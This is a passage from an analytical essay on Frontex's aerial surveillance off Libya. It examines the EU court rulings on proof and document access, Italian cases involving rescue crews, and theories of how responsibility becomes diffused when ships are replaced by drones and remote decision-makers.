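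Eurojus' *The Luxembourg Showdown* welcomes the end of Frontex's image as a "mere executor". In surveillance, Frontex can therefore no longer assume that a rescue centre's responsibility replaces its own. But survivors would need to identify a specific duty that Frontex breached, and sighting reports involve nothing equivalent to the missing return decision.

The best legal basis for challenging Frontex's surveillance flights is the ban on refoulement in the agency's founding law. The ban applies to all of Frontex's tasks, including the many flights that seem to fall outside the EU's rules for joint sea operations. A court would still have to decide whether sending a boat's position to the authorities in Tripoli amounts to handing over the people on board.

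Causation would be harder to establish than in the WS case. Frontex and Greece took part in the same return operation, whereas a Libyan crew decides for itself whether to act on a notice. Frontex could argue that the Libyan decision was the determining cause. Survivors could reply that the result is predictable when a notice reaches a force that routinely takes people back, but the Court of Justice has not said whether that would be enough to establish causation.

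### Who has to prove what?

On the same day, the Court of Justice ruled on a case that did involve a surveillance plane. Mr Hamoudi, a Syrian, says he landed on the Greek island of Samos with 21 other people on the morning of 28 April 2020. By his account, police officers took their phones and drove them back to the beach, and the authorities put them out to sea on a life raft without an engine. The Turkish coast guard picked them up the next day. He says a Frontex plane with a camera flew over twice while he was at sea.

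He sued Frontex for €500,000. His evidence was his own statement, an article by the investigative group Bellingcat, and four screenshots from its videos that he said showed him. In December 2023 the General Court dismissed the claim without a hearing, because he had not proved conclusively that he was there. The court did not ask Frontex for the documents he had requested.

The Court of Justice of the European Union (2025) found that requiring conclusive proof asked too much of the applicant. People on a raft without phones can hardly gather evidence, while Frontex was running two operations in the area and probably had relevant information. Requiring such proof would give the agency "de facto immunity".

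| Issue | General Court, 2023 | Court of Justice, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Was the claimant there? | He must prove it conclusively | A detailed, specific and consistent account is enough unless other evidence rebuts it |
| His own testimony | Generally of little value | Judges must weigh it with the other evidence |
| Frontex says it knew of no incident | Not decided | Not enough without further explanation |
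| Records that only Frontex has | The court need not ask for them | The court had to ask for them |
| Did Frontex break the law and cause harm? | Not decided | Still for the General Court to decide |

If nobody rebuts the claimant's evidence, judges must treat the pushback as proved. *Frontex before the EU Courts* (Kunst, 2026) describes the two judgments as a significant clarification of Frontex's responsibility. That seems right, although the more immediate change is that a claimant with a credible account can now get a court to look in Frontex's files.

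Hamoudi had asked for several of those files, including entries in JORA, the incident database that researchers later used to count Libyan interceptions. He said journalists had found three operations from 28 and 29 April recorded in JORA as "prevention of departure". He also wanted a report by OLAF, the EU's anti-fraud office, which his lawyers said showed that Frontex had moved aircraft away from the Aegean to avoid witnessing incidents.

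It is unclear whether the easier standard of proof would help people intercepted by a Libyan crew in the central Mediterranean. The Court of Justice was addressing pushbacks in which Frontex took part, and it described the incident on Samos as a removal from EU territory. A Libyan interception usually begins and ends outside that territory. But the judges' reasons for easing the standard apply equally off Libya, because people on a boat there rarely have evidence of who was flying overhead, while Frontex has the video.

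In a damages case over the wooden boat of 30 July 2021, judges might now have to ask Frontex for the missing evidence, which is any message it exchanged with the Libyans about the boat. But the case would need a claimant, and the researchers who studied that day could not find a confirmed passenger. Claims against EU bodies also normally expire after five years, so the deadline has probably passed.

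### Keeping the flight records secret

Sea-Watch had tried to get the records of that flight by a different route. In October 2021 Marie Naass, who worked on its advocacy, asked Frontex for everything it had on the day's aerial operation, under the EU law on public access to documents. The General Court of the European Union's *Sentencia del Tribunal General* (2024) lists what the agency found:

| Type of record | Documents |
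|---|---|
| Messages with the Libyan, Italian and Maltese authorities | 36 |
| Other internal messages | 27 |
| Daily reporting package | 6 |
| Images and video | 2, plus raw data |
| Daily report of the coordination centre | 1 |
| Minutes of the joint coordination board | 1 |

Frontex refused to release any of the 73. It said releasing them would harm public security and, in many cases, personal privacy. It also refused to release parts of them, saying it would have to remove so much that what was left would not justify the work.

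Frontex found no serious incident report for the day, and no messages between its Fundamental Rights Officer and its executive director about any incident. Libyan forces had caught every boat that Frontex aircraft recorded that day, but the agency apparently treated the day as routine, or at least did not record a possible rights violation.

Naass and Sea-Watch went to court, arguing that Frontex used the same standard wording for every refusal and never explained how records of one past event could endanger anyone. Frontex tried to have Naass removed from the case, saying she had acted only for Sea-Watch, but the judges noted that Frontex had addressed its refusals to her.

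In April 2024 the EU's General Court annulled part of Frontex's refusal to release documents. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *The General Court partially annuls the Frontex decision refusing a request* (2024), Frontex had failed to mention certain photographs and so had given no reason for withholding them. Sea-Watch says there were more than 100 of these photographs. The ruling established a right to a proper explanation for withholding them, but not a right to see them. The court upheld the rest of the refusal, which covered 36 documents that could show what Frontex told the Libyans.

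This small victory for Sea-Watch followed a defeat for transparency campaigners in 2019, when the General Court let Frontex withhold the names and types of ships that took part in Operation Triton in the summer of 2017. Luisa Izuzquiza and Arne Semsrott, who had requested the information, argued that it was out of date. The judges accepted that smugglers could still use it to learn how patrols worked. Frontex then asked the two for more than €23,000 in legal costs, a sum few private individuals could risk, and the court later cut it by more than half.

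There are legitimate reasons to keep some flight records secret. Smugglers would like to know when and where aircraft patrol, and images may identify passengers. But anyone can already see many of the routes on tracking websites, and Frontex could black out faces. The time and wording of a message sent to Tripoli in 2021 seem unlikely to help a smuggler years later.

Frontex has also withheld records covering much more than one day. It released only 86 of the thousands of documents it had identified for Human Rights Watch and Border Forensics, and in 2024 it told Denaro that her request for mayday records was too broad. Yet EUobserver (2024) reports that in March of that year the agency's director told the European Parliament there had been 2,025 sightings and 414 mayday calls in 2023. Frontex must have had some record of the maydays to count them. It may not have known what happened after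 each call, but it could have released the dates.

Under the law on public access, Frontex can keep most records secret by citing security, but judges hearing a damages claim can demand the same records and decide what they prove. After the Hamoudi judgment, a survivor with a credible account may therefore have a better chance than a journalist of finding out what Frontex knew, though the public might still never see the documents.

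### Italian courts and rescue crews

Italian judges have ruled more directly on whether a ship's captain should cooperate with Libyan forces. In February 2024 Italy's highest court upheld the conviction of the captain of the *Asso 28*, an Italian supply ship, who had picked up about 100 people near an oil platform in July 2018 and taken them back to Libya. Italy clearly had jurisdiction because the passengers were aboard an Italian ship.

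Charity crews have faced penalties for disobeying orders from rescue centres. In July 2025 Italy's Constitutional Court upheld the rule that lets the authorities detain their ships for this, but said that an order is not binding if obeying it would endanger people's lives. This gives crews a strong argument when a Libyan officer tells them to leave a boat in distress, although they still have to convince a judge after Italy has detained their ship.

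Charities often managed to do so in 2026, but a ship can still be fined if its crew refuses to contact the Libyans. The court in Agrigento released the *Trotamar III* early but upheld its fine, although the crew had told the authorities in Rome about the boat and refused only to tell those in Tripoli.

That is the same information Frontex says the law obliges it to send. The Italian rulings make it harder to argue that a rescuer who knows what happens in Libya has done everything required once the Libyans are on their way. They do not mean that Frontex should stop informing the Libyan authorities, because a captain can usually take the people aboard, whereas a pilot who keeps quiet may leave them with nobody to rescue them.

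### Could officials face criminal charges?

Some lawyers want to hold individual officials responsible, not just governments or agencies. In June 2019 Omer Shatz and Juan Branco sent a 245-page submission to the prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, accusing European officials of crimes against humanity. They argued that the EU had replaced Mare Nostrum with Triton knowing that more people would die and hoping this would deter others from crossing. They said the EU then used the Libyan Coast Guard to send people back to detention and torture.

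One document they cited was the August 2014 plan in which Frontex staff warned of more deaths. It is strong evidence that officials understood the risk, but much weaker evidence that they wanted people to die, since the same staff were asking governments to plan the withdrawal carefully. Intentions also changed as governments sent ships back in 2015 and withdrew them again in 2019.

Anyone can send the prosecutor a submission, and he does not have to open a case. In October 2025 the two lawyers followed up with a longer brief naming more than 120 European politicians and officials. The lawyers would need to connect each person to particular decisions, which is difficult when those decisions passed through 28 governments, the Commission and several agencies.

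The court has gone further in cases against Libyans. In July 2025 German police arrested Khaled El Hishri, whom prosecutors describe as a senior official at Mitiga prison in Tripoli. They accuse him of murder, torture, rape and other crimes there between 2015 and 2020. Germany handed him over to the court in December 2025, and judges scheduled a hearing for May 2026 on whether to confirm the charges, which they must do before a trial can begin.

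The charges concern what happened inside the prison, not how people got there, but the case could matter to anyone suing over interceptions because prisoners at Mitiga included migrants. A conviction would give those plaintiffs a court's findings about conditions in a Libyan prison during years when European aircraft were reporting boats to Tripoli. They would still have to prove that a particular report led a patrol boat to them.

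## How did the change move responsibility, and what part did automation play?

Such proof is hard to find partly because no single crew now deals with a boat from first sighting until its passengers land. In 2014 the crew of an Italian warship could find a boat, judge its condition, take the passengers aboard and carry them to port, and people knew which navy to complain to. On 30 July 2021 a private contractor flew the drone for Frontex, staff in Warsaw received the video, and the wooden boat was in an area where Malta was responsible for coordinating rescue. Human Rights Watch points out that the Libyan crew that caught the boat belonged to a coast guard the EU had trained and sailed a patrol boat Italy had donated.

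### The accusation and Frontex's reply

Border Forensics and Human Rights Watch accuse the EU of switching from ships to aircraft to escape its responsibilities. Border Forensics calls the result "refoulement by proxy", meaning that Libyan forces carry out returns that European crews could not lawfully make. In a joint statement quoted by Libya Update, a Libyan news site, the two organisations say Frontex's approach is "designed not to rescue people in distress" but to keep them out of the EU. Human Rights Watch also calls Frontex's definition of distress "deliberately narrow" and says it gives the agency an excuse not to alert charity ships.

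Frontex replies that it reports what it sees to the authorities in charge, as the law requires. "We have to inform them," its director, Hans Leijtens, said of the Libyan authorities in 2024, according to Arab News. On this view, the flights moved no responsibility, because the same rescue centre is in charge of those waters before and after a plane arrives.

That is accurate about formal duties, but it leaves out how the Libyan centre came to be in charge. European governments withdrew the ships that used to rescue people there, and the Italian Coast Guard helped set up the centre with EU money. The governments also had some warning, because in 2016, the year before Frontex's regular flights began, FRA published guidance for them on border work in which responsibility for rights violations is unclear, especially work that relies on non-EU countries.

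### What changed between the warship and the drone

A warship carries both lookouts and rescue boats, so a crew that learns of a sinking boat can usually help. Long-range aircraft let a government recall its ships without losing most of its view of the sea. Most of Frontex's rescue-related sightings now come from flights, and Frontex normally has no ship to send to the boats they spot.

States can use aircraft without giving up ships. Italy flew a Predator drone during Mare Nostrum and sent warships to the boats it found, and in 2026 Frontex flew drones from an Italian patrol ship. Officials can also know about a boat and fail to act when no aircraft is involved, as the Rome centre did in 2013 after phone calls from a sinking boat.

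Responsibility for decisions is now divided among several organisations. Contractors such as DEA Aviation and the Airbus subsidiary ADAS supply the aircraft, and their pilots answer for flight safety. A team leader in Warsaw decides whether to send a mayday, a national rescue centre decides which ship to send, and a Libyan crew decides whether to go. Each can, with some justification, say that someone else is responsible. The pilot follows Frontex's orders, the team leader has no ship, and an officer in Rome can say the boat is in Libya's region.

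Live video let the team leader work from Warsaw. Hiring contractors and dividing the sea between rescue centres took only contracts and declarations, and a government can leave rescue to others without new technology. The Malta Migration Archive counts at least 34 times in 2025 when Libyan forces entered Malta's search and rescue region, taking more than 1,500 people back to Libya. It says the Maltese authorities "allowed" this, which is a little strong because Malta cannot simply keep foreign ships out of international waters. But Malta was responsible for coordinating rescue there and could have tried to get another ship to the boats first.

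Frontex staff also gained discretion that a captain doesn't have. A captain who misjudges a boat can stay beside it and reconsider an hour later. When someone in Warsaw decides that a boat does not need a mayday, nearby ships may never hear about the boat, and their captains then have no duty to go to its aid.

The exact test for sending a distress call is unclear. Monroy reports that the pilot sends one when the crew considers a boat unseaworthy. Frontex described a stricter test to the Ombudsman and said the team leader decides. If unseaworthiness were enough, almost every smugglers' dinghy would qualify, yet in 2025 Frontex sent only about one mayday for every four rescue-related sightings. The agency's rules create this discretion, which would exist even if every aircraft had a crew.

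The evidence of what happened has also moved. People picked up by rescue ships land in Europe, where they can talk to lawyers and journalists. People picked up by a Libyan crew may end up in detention, and much of the evidence of what Europeans knew is in Frontex's files. Surveillance technology probably creates more evidence than a ship's log did, but Frontex decides how much to release, subject to the courts. It released none of the 73 documents it identified about its flights on 30 July 2021. Fayol and Harari needed leaked internal files from Operation IRINI to count the boats that Frontex had found before Libyan forces stopped them.

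| Change | What technology contributed | What people decided |
|---|---|---|
| Officials see boats they cannot reach | Long flights and cameras | To withdraw ships and keep aircraft |
| Several organisations share the decisions | Live video to Warsaw | To hire contractors and support a Libyan rescue centre |
| Staff have more discretion over who hears of a boat | Very little | When to send a mayday and whom to email |
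| The agency holds most of the evidence | Video and digital records | What to keep and what to release |

Governments and Frontex could reverse every decision in the right-hand column without grounding a single aircraft.

### The aircraft also left a trail

Frontex's critics could get evidence about surveillance aircraft that they could not have got about warships. After the deaths of 2011, researchers had only drift models and satellite radar to look for the warship that survivors described. Ten years later, Border Forensics could buy the drone's flight path from a public tracking site. Using a method adapted from earlier projects that searched flight data for unusual patterns, it found that each Frontex aircraft watched its own part of the sea.

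Flight tracks are much better at showing where an aircraft was than what anyone on the ground did. A loop in a track can show that a drone probably found a boat, but only the messages can show whom Frontex told and when. In September 2026, Sea-Watch recorded a radio call in which a drone pilot confirmed giving a boat's position to the Libyans. Frontex says it does not record its radio traffic, so the charity's recording may be the only one.

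### Charity planes and the alert rule

Like Frontex's aircraft, charity planes can find boats but cannot take anyone aboard. Sea-Watch operates Seabird 1, and SOS Méditerranée runs Albatross with the pilots' group HPI, according to LaPresse's *Migranti, 11 cadaveri in mare nel Mediterraneo Centrale* (2026). Albatross's crew found the 11 bodies in the water in August 2026. On 30 July 2021, a Sea-Watch crew filmed the *Ras Jadir* chasing the wooden boat but could not stop it.

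The main difference is whom the crews alert. Charity planes search on behalf of the rescue ships that Frontex leaves off its email list, and they do not routinely alert Libyan forces. Italian authorities grounded the charity plane Colibri 2 for 20 days in 2025, partly because its crew had not systematically alerted the Libyan Coast Guard and Tunisia's National Guard, according to Sea-Watch's *Factsheet July December 2025* (2026). Sea-Watch says the crew followed maritime and human rights law.

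Two alerts in September 2026 had different results. On the 26th, the drone pilot messaged the Libyans, and a patrol boat took the passengers back to Libya. Three days later, the hotline Alarm Phone told the crew of the charity ship *Aurora* about a boat between Tunisia and Italy. It had been wrecked and at least six people were missing, but the *Aurora* picked up 28 survivors, some of whom had reached a gas platform. Monroy reports that Tunisia's rescue centre coordinated the operation. Italy let the ship land the survivors on Lampedusa. The hotline's message brought a rescue ship and the alert from an advanced drone did not, but the boats were in different places, so the comparison proves little by itself.

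Rules and orders probably matter more than whether the watcher is on a ship, in a plane or at a screen. In 2009, Italian crews who were fully equipped to rescue people took them aboard and carried them to Tripoli because those were their orders. Frontex sent many more maydays after Fabrice Leggeri left in 2022, although it was still using the same type of aircraft.

However, better alert rules would not replace the missing ships. Only eight charity ships were working in the central Mediterranean in July 2026, and a mayday doesn't help if no ship is close enough to respond. The share of Frontex sightings that ended in Libyan interception also rose again in 2025, despite the more frequent maydays. And a charity crew that didn't tell the Libyans about a sinking boat when nobody else was near would be taking the risk that Leijtens says he will never take. The best test would be to compare what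 happened to boats that charity planes and Frontex aircraft found at similar distances from Libya, but nobody seems to have done this.

### The problem of many hands

Philosophers and social scientists have several ideas about how responsibility gets lost in complex systems, and three seem most relevant here. The oldest is the "problem of many hands", which the political theorist Dennis Thompson describes in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). He argues that so many officials contribute to what a modern state does that it is hard to hold any of them morally responsible.

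In *Responsibility for Failures of Government*, Thompson (2014) rejects two common ways of assigning blame, which are to blame whoever is at the top and to blame the organisation as a whole. Thompson says a leader who "takes responsibility" typically suffers few consequences, and the gesture often ends the search for anyone else at fault. Blaming only the organisation treats all its members as equally guilty or equally innocent.

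He would judge each official separately. As Thompson (2004), in *The Problem of Many Hands*, puts it, people are responsible for outcomes insofar as they cause them and do not act in ignorance or under compulsion. Frontex's managers could try to use each of these conditions as an excuse:

- **Cause.** They can say that Libyan crews would have found the boats anyway. That is true of some boats, but probably not of many far from the coast.
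- **Ignorance.** They can hardly claim not to know what happens in Libya, since UN bodies have been reporting it for years.
- **Compulsion.** They can say the law makes them inform Tripoli. It does not make them leave charity ships off the email.

Some people have better excuses than others. A contractor's pilot has little say over who receives the emails, while the managers who set the alert rules have a good deal of say. The ministers who withdrew the ships were under political pressure, but nobody forced them to do it.

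Thompson also suggests describing a failure more narrowly. It is almost impossible to say who is responsible for all 1,342 deaths recorded on the route in 2025, but much easier to ask why nobody told the *Sea-Watch 3* about a wooden boat some 30 nautical miles away, because someone was on duty that day and someone had written the rules. Thompson admits, however, that a large organisational failure can cause more harm than individual wrongdoing accounts for.

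He proposes an independent investigation, after which specific people would be appointed to oversee the system and be held responsible for fixing it. He criticises the US commission on the attacks of September 2001 for writing that "information was not shared" without naming who had failed to share it. An inquiry into deaths at sea could easily make the same mistake.

Frontex already has something like an overseer in its Fundamental Rights Officer, Jonas Grimheden. His office has raised serious concerns about sharing sightings with countries accused of abuse, but the same alerts continue. Thompson notes that people who know about a defect may lack the power to fix it, and Grimheden seems to be in that situation.

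### A responsibility gap?

Andreas Matthias's 2004 paper *The responsibility gap* is about machines that learn. Normally the operator is responsible for a machine that works as specified, and the manufacturer is responsible for a faulty one. But a learning machine changes its own rules as it runs. One of his examples is a lift that adapts to a building's traffic and strands an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour. He argues that if neither the manufacturer nor the operator could have predicted this, nobody had enough control to be fairly held responsible.

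This describes Frontex's flights poorly. Eurosur's software helps track ships, but people assess the boats and choose whom to alert, so someone does have control. A drone pilot in Malta also has far more control than the technician in another of Matthias's examples, who steers a Mars rover through a sandstorm with a 20-minute signal delay and is not to blame when it falls into a hole.

A responsibility gap could open if Frontex let machine-learning software decide which boats were in danger. But people would still have to choose which mistakes to tolerate. Matthias describes a cancer-detection program whose makers accepted more false alarms so that it would hardly ever miss a tumour. Frontex would similarly have to choose between sending too many maydays and missing sinking boats. Whoever made that choice could still be held responsible for it, even if nobody could predict a particular error.

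### A moral crumple zone?

In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) describes cases where people blame the nearest human operator for the failure of a system that the operator barely controlled. The name comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The operator absorbs the blame in a similar way, but this protects the technology's reputation rather than a person.

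Her main examples include Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing 228 people. Ice blocked the plane's speed sensors, the autopilot handed control back to the pilots, and they reacted wrongly. News reports concentrated on the pilots, although Airbus already knew about the sensor problem and had begun replacing the part. Coverage does not always focus on the operators. When a radiation machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, its operators could not see the error, and months of inquiry had traced the fault to the manufacturer before the public heard about it.

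The Cutro trial looks a little like a moral crumple zone, because the six defendants are officers who dealt with the boat that night, while the people who wrote the procedures are not on trial. But no automated system took control away from the officers, and if the coast guard's testimony is right, they could have asked for help. In the Pylos case, the head of the Greek Coast Guard is among those charged, so blame has not been limited to the nearest crew.

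Distance has mostly protected the people who operate the surveillance off Libya. The pressure falls more on those who meet the boats, such as the captain of the *Nexus*, whom Greek officials reportedly threatened to arrest if he landed the people he had rescued. Much like the operators Elish describes, he had little control over what happened next, but governments rather than a machine put him in that position.

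Elish's argument may become more relevant if Frontex automates more of the work. One government has asked Frontex to keep a person "in the loop" in rescues, but Elish warns that doing so does not guarantee good judgement. People tend to pay less attention as automation takes over, and they are bad at stepping in suddenly. An officer who had watched software sort boats for ten hours could easily miss the one it had wrongly marked as safe, and would then be the obvious person to blame.

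For now, Thompson's account fits best. Many people could have acted differently, and the difficulty is working out how much each should answer for.

### Was it deliberate?

Officials can be responsible for results they foresaw but did not want. But to show that the system was "designed" to prevent rescue, its critics need evidence of intent. Flight hours and interception counts do not show intent, because they would be much the same if Frontex were trying to save lives and doing it badly.

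There is good evidence that governments wanted to avoid landing people in Europe. In 2019 they withdrew Sophia's ships because they could not agree on who would take the people rescued. They also wanted fewer people to cross, as EU leaders said in the Malta Declaration of 2017. According to Human Rights Watch, EU interior ministers approved a plan in late 2022 that strengthened cooperation with Libya and aerial surveillance, while stressing the need to prevent deaths at sea. So governments treated the flights as part of a policy that also relied on Libyan patrols.

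The evidence about Frontex is more mixed. It leased no ships, sent very few maydays under Leggeri and still leaves charities off its alerts. But it now sends many more maydays, has dropped life rafts to people in danger, and offered Greece help four times in the *Adriana* case. A written instruction to keep rescue ships uninformed so that Libyan crews would arrive first would largely settle the question, but none seems to have surfaced.

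There is no good evidence that officials wanted people to drown, and in 2014 Frontex's own staff warned of the danger.

Managers' intentions matter less as the results of their decisions become better known. In 2017 a manager might have hoped that informing other countries' rescue centres would usually get people to safety. By 2026 Frontex had told the European Parliament that Libyan crews picked up the passengers in about a third of the previous year's sightings. Anyone who keeps the alert rules unchanged now knows roughly what will happen.

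### Questions to ask before replacing responders with sensors

A government or company that wants to replace people who can respond with cameras or other sensors should be able to answer these questions before the responders leave:

- **Who must act on an alert, and with what?** Naming an office is not enough. The Libyan rescue centre existed mostly on paper when it took over its region.
- **How long will help take to arrive?** The drones on the Italian patrol ship could see boats more than five hours' sailing away. The boat from al-Zawiya capsized about six hours after it left.
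- **Who else hears the alert?** If the nearest capable rescuer is not on the list, someone should have to give a reason in writing.
- **What happens if nobody responds?** There should be a deadline, and a named person who must then call someone else.
- **Who checks again after deciding that a case is not urgent?** At Cutro, the plane turned back for fuel and the weather was bad.
- **Where will the people end up?** Counting every pickup as a rescue hides the difference between Lampedusa and a Libyan prison.
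- **Who outside the organisation can see the records?** Families and courts should not have to depend on leaks.
- **Who can change the system if it keeps causing harm?** That person needs the power to change the rules or stop the flights, as well as the right to write a critical report.
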